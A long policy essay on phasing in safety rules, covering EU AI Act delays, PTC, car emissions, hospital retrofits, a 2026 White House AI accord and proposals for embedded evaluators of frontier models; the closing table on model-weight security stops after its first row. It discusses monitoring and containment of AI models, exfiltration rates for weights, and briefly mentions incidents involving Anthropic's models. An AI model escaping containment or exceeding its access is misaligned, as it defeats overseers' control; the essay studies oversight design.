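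On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply, and systems built into regulated products twelve. If the confirmation came late or never, the rules would have applied anyway from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

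The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the trigger and fixed the start dates at those two latest dates. A Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that they hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable (*Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, 2026). The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

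| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state has at least one AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Older generative systems mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the transparency duties for new systems. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Other changes ease the burden on firms. The law no longer makes companies ensure a particular level of AI knowledge among their staff, and it moves most requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's separate machinery law. Machine makers are now waiting for the Commission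 to write those requirements, which it has until August 2028 to do.

Digital rights groups opposed the delay. The main objection is that people applying for jobs, loans or school places must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, though they did not cause the standards to be late. The delay also rewards companies that did nothing to prepare. The extra time may not be enough, either. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons who welcomed it, pointed out that companies still depend on secondary measures that officials have yet to finish. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to decide in 2027 whether to grant another delay.

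The objection about lost protection is serious, but it is weaker for requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet. If the rules had started in August 2026, companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and careless ones could have claimed that almost anything complied. The EU could have reduced the harm from the delay by postponing only the duties that need technical standards and starting the others, such as keeping records and reporting serious incidents, on time.

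### A fixed date or a readiness trigger

The fixed dates were the latest the Commission's plan would have allowed, so the trigger could only have made the rules apply sooner. For example, if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 February 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from August, four months before the fixed date. Parliament and the Council gave up the possibility of an earlier start so that companies would know the date in advance.

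That certainty matters a lot when compliance takes a long time. Under a trigger, a company gets only as much notice as the law sets after the announcement, and six months is too short for much of the work. Most medical device certifications, for example, take more than a year. A company that waited for the announcement would be late, but to start earlier it would have to work without the finished standard, just as it would under a fixed date.

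A trigger can also give firms a reason to delay the event that sets it off. Four large freight railroads were jointly developing the standards for the most widely used type of PTC. By 2015, seven years after the law, the industry had finished 27 of the 34 standards that would let different railroads' systems work together. The largest freight railroads expected to spend more than $9 billion on PTC. If Congress had tied the deadline to those standards, the railroads could have postponed that spending by working slowly. The Commission's plan limited this risk by including final dates and leaving the decision to officials.

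But fixed dates have a poor record in these cases. Legislators moved the dates for PTC, medical devices and high-risk AI because the means of compliance weren't ready, and the changes often came very late. European companies spent eight months not knowing whether the AI rules would start in August 2026. Firms that expect a date to move have little more certainty than they would with a trigger.

A trigger works best when it depends on something that outsiders can measure and regulated firms can't easily influence. The waiting time for an assessment is a reasonable choice if the regulator counts only firms with complete files. Otherwise, firms could lengthen the queue by sending in poor applications. For missing standards, a fixed date with a fallback is probably better. The regulator would publish its own simpler instructions well before the date, and firms would follow those if the official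 standards were late. Similarly, the AI Act already lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" where suitable standards are missing.

Neither approach suits an activity that could cause a catastrophe. As with phase-ins, the regulator should instead hold back the activity itself until firms can show that it is safe.

### Sandboxes, help desks, evaluators and templates

The EU's main supply measure for AI developers is supervised testing in regulatory sandboxes. The amended Act provides for an EU-level sandbox, run by the Commission's AI Office, as well as national ones. It also lets countries allow some real-world tests outside the sandboxes. But a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, will give companies only four months to use it before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. A sandbox also handles few companies at a time, so it will help the rest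 only if the regulator publishes what it learns.

A help desk can reach far more companies for the same money. In the PTC programme, five railroads told GAO that the FRA had been helpful, but two others said they never got an answer to their requests to exclude some track from the requirement, and assumed the FRA had agreed. A help desk should therefore have a deadline for replies and publish its answers so other firms can use them. Regulators should also record how many firms that asked for help went on to comply. Otherwise they can report only how many firms made contact, as with Project Spectrum.

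Governments can pay to train independent evaluators of AI models, cover their computing costs, or employ them directly. New certifiers took a long time to get approval under the medical device rules, which suggests starting this support well before the duty takes effect. A government could also guarantee evaluators a minimum number of contracts each year, so that a postponed rule doesn't drive them out of the field. Funding alone isn't enough for checks that require evaluators to work inside the developer's company, because only the developer can allow that.

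A template for safety cases could be the cheapest measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases resemble the safety plans that railroads wrote for PTC. The FRA gave railroads a template for the implementation plans that came first, and the railroads later developed one for parts of the safety plans. In the queue example, a template that let each assessor finish 15 reviews a year instead of 10 would save a full year.

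The railroads could share a plan because they were installing the same type of equipment. AI models differ more, and a developer could copy a convincing argument that isn't true of its own model. A template should therefore standardise the questions, the definitions and the format of the evidence, but each developer should make its own argument that its model is safe.

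## Keeping deadlines credible while the rule phases in

A deadline can slip because equipment or certifiers are scarce, as with train control and medical devices, but also because firms expect an extension. A firm that expects one has less reason to prepare, and if enough firms are unprepared when the deadline arrives, the regulator has to extend it.

Suppose ten companies supply something essential, and each must install a safety system by a deadline. Being late saves a company $10 million. If three or fewer are late, the regulator closes them until they comply, which costs each $50 million, and the others fill the gap. If four or more are late, the public can't do without them, so the regulator extends the deadline for everyone.

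A company that expects its rivals to be ready will get ready too, because being late would cost it a net $40 million. A company that expects at least three rivals to be late can safely be late too and keep the $10 million. If the companies all share either expectation, it will turn out to be correct. A company in doubt will wait only if it thinks the chance of an extension is above 80%. A passing rumour is unlikely to make companies that confident, but they could become that confident if the regulator extended its last three deadlines.

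A smaller penalty can work better here. If the regulator would actually collect a $12 million fine from all ten companies, being late costs each company more than it saves, whatever its rivals do. The threat of a $50 million closure doesn't deter companies when most of them are late.

### American car emissions in the 1970s

The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. Equitable Growth (2016) calls it probably the most famous US example of "technology-forcing" law, because no existing technology could meet its standards. Gerard and Lave (2005) also study it as an example in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*. Carmakers couldn't legally sell cars that missed the limits, and the fine for doing so was up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

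Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that the Act also let the head of EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so, but the companies asking for more time had much of the evidence. Since 1969, a consent decree had also forbidden them to share research on emission controls, which made it even harder to find out what was possible.

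EPA refused carmakers' first request for an extra year in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back, partly because it thought a wrong refusal would do more damage than a wrong extension, and EPA granted the year in 1973. Congress added a second year in 1974, and EPA added a third in 1975. By the summer of 1977, carmakers were about to start building 1978 models that did not comply, and they warned that factories would close. Congress then gave them until 1980 to meet the hydrocarbon limit and 1981 to meet the carbon monoxide limit, and it loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

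Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed the episode as a game in which firms may hold back innovation. A carmaker that demonstrates a working device shows the regulator that the standard is feasible, so it and its competitors lose the deadline extension. If no carmaker has a device, the regulator can't tell whether the standard is impossible to meet or nobody tried hard enough.

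It is hard to say how much of this went on. Honda, a small newcomer, showed by early 1973 that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, which suggests that the larger companies could have done more. But making one small engine comply is much easier than redesigning Detroit's whole range, and the carmakers did develop new technology. State of the Planet, a Columbia University site, quotes the late Cornell professor Ann Johnson, who concluded that strict emission standards forced carmakers to innovate.

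The way EPA granted the first extension probably helped. The agency set interim limits for 1975, stricter in California than elsewhere, and most new cars needed a catalytic converter to meet them. The public therefore got much of the benefit on time, even though carmakers had an extra year.

### California's hospitals

After an earthquake near Los Angeles in 1971, California required new hospitals to be strong enough to keep operating through an earthquake. After another in 1994 killed at least 57 people, the state extended the requirement to existing hospitals in two stages. They had until 2008 to make sure their buildings would stay standing in a major earthquake, and until 2030 to make sure the buildings could keep working after one.

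The first deadline moved repeatedly. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, a page from HCAI, the state department that runs the programme, lists 17 laws since 2000. Not all of them changed a date, but these are some that did.

| Year of law | Who could get more time | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | City and county hospitals, and others in serious financial hardship | From 2013 to 2020, if they replaced the building |
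| 2011 | Hospitals assessed on the building's strength, the care the area would lose, and their finances | Up to seven years |
| 2018 | Hospitals that applied by April 2019 and met certain conditions | From 2020 to July 2022, or to January 2025 for a rebuild |
| 2024 | Small, rural and some other hospitals | Up to three years after 2030 |

By autumn 2024, about 20 hospitals still had a building that did not meet the first standard, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. Many more hospitals, 251 of the state's 410 (61%), had buildings that did not meet the second standard, for a total of 674 buildings. The California Hospital Association's *SB 1432 Fact Sheet*, written in support of a later deadline, gives nearly the same percentage.

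The hospitals blame cost. A RAND study that their association paid for estimated that meeting the 2030 standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion, or more than $92 million per building on average. Unions reply that hospitals have had 30 years and that most have the money. Both have a point, since in early 2024 the most profitable quarter of hospitals had margins of 13% while the bottom quarter was losing 5%. State help for small and rural hospitals amounted to $2 million to $3 million a year and a one-time payment of $50 million, which would not cover one average building. Some hospitals can't pay, but their difficulties also give hospitals that can pay an excuse not to.

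In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for up to five more years. He wanted extensions only for hospitals with "demonstrated need and a clear path to compliance", and signed the narrower law in the table's last row. Two years earlier, he had vetoed an extension for a single hospital in Alameda, which turned out not to need the extra time it had asked for. The hospital and its local health district used property tax money to help back a loan, and they expect to finish the $25 million retrofit in 2027, three years early. One hospital is weak evidence, and most can't draw on a local tax.

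The 2024 law is also better designed than its predecessors. HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline* (2025) sets out how the department will grant the delays. A hospital had to submit a compliance plan by 1 January 2026 and have it approved, according to HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan and Delays Beyond the 2030 Deadline*. If a building needed an engineering evaluation, that was due a year earlier. The state therefore knows four years ahead which hospitals expect to be late, while it still has time to act. A hospital that didn't apply can't get an extension unless the legislature passes another law.

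### What to ask for in return for extra time

A firm that gets extra time can usually do something useful straight away. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied this idea to its 2009 cybersecurity rule for power plants. A complete programme meant assessing a very large number of digital devices at each plant. The commission and the industry agreed on eight milestones, with the first seven due by the end of 2012. By then each plant had to have a cybersecurity team, a list of its critical systems, and controls on portable devices such as memory sticks. It also had to install one-way connections that let data out of the most sensitive networks but not in, and protect the equipment whose failure would be most dangerous.

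The eighth milestone, the complete programme, came years later. Many plants asked for more time to reach it, and the commission agreed, in many cases extending the deadline to the end of 2017. The delay was much less dangerous than it would have been in 2012, because plants had already closed the easiest routes for an attacker. Inspectors began checking the first seven milestones in 2013, without waiting for the eighth.

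A good milestone is something a firm has done, such as signing a contract or passing a test, because plans and meetings are easier to produce and prove less. Each missed milestone should have a modest consequence, since a regulator can impose a small fine on one firm in year two much more easily than it can close half an industry in year five. It also helps to publish which firms met their milestones because, in the example with ten companies, a company that can see eight rivals on schedule knows that no general extension is coming.

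Requiring proof of progress before granting an extension lets a regulator distinguish firms that ran into trouble from firms that waited. But if no firm has made progress, the regulator will still face pressure to extend the deadline for all of them, so it also needs to charge a fee for extensions.

The fee should be slightly more than the firm gains by being late. At an interest rate of 5%, putting off a $92 million retrofit saves a hospital about $4.6 million a year, so an annual fee of $5 million would remove the gain. Congress took this approach with heavy truck engines in 1977, when it let manufacturers sell engines that missed a new standard if they paid a penalty on each one. EPA sets the penalty so that complying rivals are at no disadvantage, increases it over time, and sets an upper limit on emissions that manufacturers can't pay to exceed. A fee does the most harm to firms that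 are late because they are poor. Those firms could instead pay into a locked account and withdraw the money only for the work.

Finally, an extension should end automatically on a fixed date, so that the firm needs a new decision to keep it. Officials also have to be willing to enforce the consequence of expiry. Few would close an island's only hospital, but they might stop it from using an unsafe building for routine operations. American carmakers faced a penalty that would have shut down the industry, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would impose it.

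### Checking before the final date

When a firm can't comply and can't get more time, it may falsely report that it has complied. In July 2014 China lowered its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. Monitors in the chimneys took hourly readings, which provinces published online.

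Karplus and colleagues compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements, which plant managers could not alter. They had data on 256 plants in four provinces, and used 35 that stood fairly far from other power plants for the comparison. Where the limit was 200, the reported concentration fell by 32.5% after the deadline and the satellite measure by 20.8%. A gap of that size isn't suspicious, because satellites also pick up pollution from other sources. Where the limit was 50, the reported concentration fell by 51%, but the satellite measure did not fall at all. (The study uses log points, so the 51% is an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

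Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the strict regions had few isolated plants. If the satellite had followed the monitors as closely there as elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of around 33%, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall much above 20%. Nearby factories didn't account for the difference either. Managers may have falsified readings, or moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. Plants in the strict regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. The penalty for false data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so managers who couldn't meet the limit had an incentive to falsify their data.

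Even on the reported figures, nearly half the plants in the strict regions did not comply in June 2016, two years after the deadline. Those that failed tended to have smaller, older boilers that were hard to upgrade. Karplus and colleagues suggest giving plants more time to meet tough standards, while making clear that enforcement will be strict. So a regulator that wants a credible deadline should set one that firms can meet.

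The comparison was possible only because the monitors had been publishing readings since November 2013, before the deadline. Starting early also lets a regulator find faulty monitors and confused firms while mistakes do little harm, and can reveal that a test is easy to game, as happened with European cars. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that an EU emission standard missed its target. Carmakers cut their official emission ratings by 14% when the standard was introduced, partly with better technology and partly by gaming the tests.

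### AI duties that start before the penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the US International Trade Administration, the science ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

Firms did need help. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey in which 98% of 101 AI startups had no system for complying, and nearly half were unfamiliar with the law's details. The ministry opened a help desk on the first day. According to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*, the desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, and the ministry then published a casebook of common questions.

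The grace period has two weaknesses as a way of getting firms ready. First, it has no fixed end date. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. Second, the ministry suspended investigations as well as fines, so it gave up its best way of learning which firms are preparing. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

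The grace period matters less than this suggests, at least for the most powerful models. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the criteria for the law's safety duties. The ministry can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. That is too little to matter much to a large developer, even without a grace period.

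The EU also let duties begin before penalties, but it set a date for the penalties to start. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers could sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The Commission said that if signatories did not carry out every commitment at once, it would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them during the first year. After that, it could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

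This gives developers more reason to prepare than the Korean arrangement does, because they knew the date and the fine is large enough to matter. The EU also kept to the date, even though it was postponing its rules for high-risk systems at the time. But good faith is harder to check than a step with a set date, and a signatory could have left the hardest work until the last few months.

### The White House Accord

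The American arrangement has dates but no legal penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported on the voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes its four layers:

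- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

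The Accord had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider would need to see.

| Date | What each company will do | Evidence that it has done so |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's budget and its power to stop a release |
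| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance | A summary of its findings |

Only the roadmap has to be announced. The last pledge is also worded more weakly than the rest, since the White House statement that CNA quotes commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

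The first deadlines require little of companies that, as Crowell & Moring note, often have internal safety teams already. Nuclear plants also started by forming a team, but by the same date they had to install equipment that kept attackers out. The Accord sets no deadline for working controls or, as Stan points out, for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still keep its promise. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company can also choose who audits it.

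The signatories will meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could spread good practice, but companies that write their own standard have an obvious reason to choose one they can all easily satisfy. Outsiders may not be able to judge the result. When the administration finished a separate voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, it would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

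### What happened to the 2023 pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave each company a point for every item that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

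The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Five of the Accord's six signatories were in the study, and they averaged 71%. Besides OpenAI, they were Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Meta at 67% and Nvidia at 50%.

Companies scored best on commitments they had other reasons to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. The commitment closest to the Accord's first deadline was to empower trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection got that point.

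These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. A developer has good reasons not to publish every detail of its security, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that two researchers scoring independently disagreed on about a quarter of the items. The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because no one knows what the companies would have done without them.

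But the uncertainty is itself a reason to doubt voluntary milestones. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, and a promise that can't be checked puts little pressure on anyone. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define completion, fit each company's role, and require public evidence, such as a report after six months. The Accord improves on the 2023 pledges by setting dates, but so far it doesn't define completion or require such a report.

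Publishing the auditors' names, terms and main findings would fix much of this, and the published material could omit details that would help an attacker. The companies would still need a reason to meet the harder milestones. The Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Congress is considering a bill with many of the same principles, the FRONTIER Act. If the bill set a date for legal duties to begin for any company without a completed audit, the companies would have much more reason to finish one.

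## Applying this to stricter frontier AI safety rules

Frontier developers check their own models because they promised to in the White House Accord. The chief executive of one signatory now wants Congress to require much stricter checks. To carry them out, the companies would need staff and buildings that mostly don't exist yet.

### The requirements now on the table

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Summaries by Common Dreams and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) give its five requirements:

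- A developer assesses the risks before it trains a frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block one that it judges unsafe.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- A powerful new model waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before the company uses it to help build a successor.
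- A company whose models pass set levels of capability can't go further until its safeguards have caught up.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These requirements need very different amounts of transition support. A developer can obey a waiting period on the day the law takes effect, because it only has to wait. The thresholds can't bind until people agree on how to measure capability and safeguards. Testing, embedded evaluation and reading risk assessments all require trained people.

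A risk assessment could take the form of a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one that aims to show that a model has less than a one in ten million chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case would lapse once further training exceeds 10% of the original compute, so a developer that keeps improving a model would need to keep writing new ones. They also warn that developers and regulators must build the capacity to review safety cases.

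### Who supports the proposals and who doesn't

Other lab leaders have backed the general idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of an earlier Amodei essay within hours of its publication in September, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But Amodei asked for less in that essay. He proposed embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks with governments such as China's, according to The Indian Express, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a 90-day wait. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework would not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the labs to police themselves.

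The Trump administration doesn't want to slow AI development. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and has called the people urging a slowdown "negative forces", according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He also argues that strict rules would help China catch up.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the proposals are too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who develop such systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

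Others doubt that Anthropic means it. The draft bill that its representatives took to Congress in October would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge for one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed did that much harm. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice.

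The most important objection for transition design is that such rules entrench incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, said they would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and then shut others out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, has made a similar complaint. This objection is weaker if the law covers few companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework, on which the October bill builds, would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Startups would be exempt, but a small company with a dangerous model might be too.

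### What a six-week delay cost Anthropic

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

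This is one of the few real figures on what a frontier developer will give up for safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

That figure is uncertain, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had postponed a training run by "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay hardly hurt short-term sales, since the company had released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the news.

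A delay required by law would put each American company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, because its domestic rivals would have to wait too. A six-week rule would therefore probably do less competitive harm than Anthropic's choice suggests. We can infer little from that choice about a rule that lasts for years.

### Finding enough embedded evaluators

If a law covered eight developers and each needed 12 embedded evaluators, they would have to fill 96 posts. Only six people are known to be doing this job already. They work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and have had company laptops, office space and broad access to Anthropic's internal systems since October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Two other organisations, SecureBio and Faculty, are at an earlier stage and have narrower access.

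Twelve per company is a guess and could be low. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Automation could lower the number. In October, Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Evaluators would have to test a developer's tools before relying on them.

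Most researchers who could be recruited to evaluate frontier systems already work for the labs that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Other governments will also be hiring evaluators. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint call for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and California has passed laws that set standards for evaluators' organisations and create a registry.

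The work is new, so recruits will mostly have to learn it from people who have done it. If each experienced evaluator can train one newcomer in six months while still working, and nobody leaves, the number of experienced evaluators doubles every six months until it reaches 96. The table compares starting with METR's six alone and starting with those six plus 12 people seconded from public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

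| Months after the start | Evaluators, starting from 6 | Developers fully staffed | Evaluators, starting from 18 | Developers fully staffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 36 | 3 |
| 12 | 24 | 2 | 72 | 6 |
| 18 | 48 | 4 | 96 | 8 |
| 24 | 96 | 8 | 96 | 8 |

Twelve secondments bring full coverage forward by six months and triple the number of developers covered after a year, but the institutes lose experienced staff. The American institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and would complete fewer if its best people were on secondment. A secondment of 12 to 18 months, with a replacement in training from the first day, limits this loss.

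The weakest assumption is that no evaluators leave. If AI companies hire away one in five every six months, their number grows by 60% in each period instead of doubling, and METR's six would take almost three years to become 96. Pay therefore matters as much as training. So does a rule barring evaluators from working for a company within, say, a year of inspecting it, although too long a ban would discourage people from becoming evaluators.

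A training fund would be cheap. Training 78 newcomers for six months each would cost about $20 million, assuming $500,000 a year per person. That is still twice the $10 million that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions for CAISI, so Congress would have to provide new money.

A regulator can combine these measures. It should start the training fund and the secondments as soon as the law passes, and cover the developers with the most capable models first, since company size is a poor guide to danger. Based on the figures in the table, the first three developers would have full teams after six months, the next three after a year and the last two after 18 months. Every developer, including those covered later, could issue laptops, open accounts and settle confidentiality terms within 60 days, because none of this requires evaluators. No developer could then blame the shortage of evaluators for its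 own delay.

Getting evaluators access could be harder than finding them. METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi doubts that the labs have delivered the full employee-like access they promised. A law should therefore list what evaluators can see, rather than leave the meaning of "employee-like" to negotiation.

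### Evaluators whom the developers pay

A team of 12 evaluators at $500,000 each costs $6 million a year, or 0.6% of a $1 billion research budget. Developers with budgets that large can afford this, so the public has no reason to pay the evaluators' wages. But an evaluator who depends on a company's money may judge it too leniently.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators who want next year's contract would still have a reason to please the client, though a less direct one. Anthropic and OpenAI also currently choose who reviews them. Anthropic's own conditions for independence are stricter than the bill's payment rule. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

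The simplest remedy is to have developers pay for evaluators without choosing them. Each developer would pay a levy into a common fund, which the regulator would use to hire evaluators' organisations, assign them to companies for fixed terms and rotate them. A developer could object to a particular team for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not dismiss it. Only one organisation has experience with embedded work, so rotation will have little effect for the first year or two. This is a reason to spend part of the training fund on founding others.

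Publication needs similar care. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly question the redactions. That arrangement will probably come under strain. When METR published a separate study of Anthropic's pace of development in November, the company redacted much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the redactions. If the regulator always received the full text, companies could keep secrets from rivals without hiding dangers from the government.

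### Protecting model weights

Evaluators mostly need training, but the security of model weights also depends on buildings and hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states' hacking agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. RAND thought that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

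A law that demanded level 5 immediately would be impossible to obey, but giving everyone four years to reach it would leave the weights exposed in the meantime. Anthropic's recent work suggests that many improvements can be made faster. According to Freedom Bunker, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company changed its containment and monitoring systems within about a month of two incidents involving its models.

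One quick measure is to cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At a cap of one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy it, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing. The same theft would take under half an hour at 1,200 megabytes a second.

The table divides the work by how long it might take. The times are rough guesses, and a regulator should replace them with dates from builders' and suppliers' quotes.

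| Work | Rough time | Limit until it is done | What government can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every copy of the weights, delete spares and cut the list of people with access | 2 to 6 weeks | No new copies | Warnings about current attack methods |
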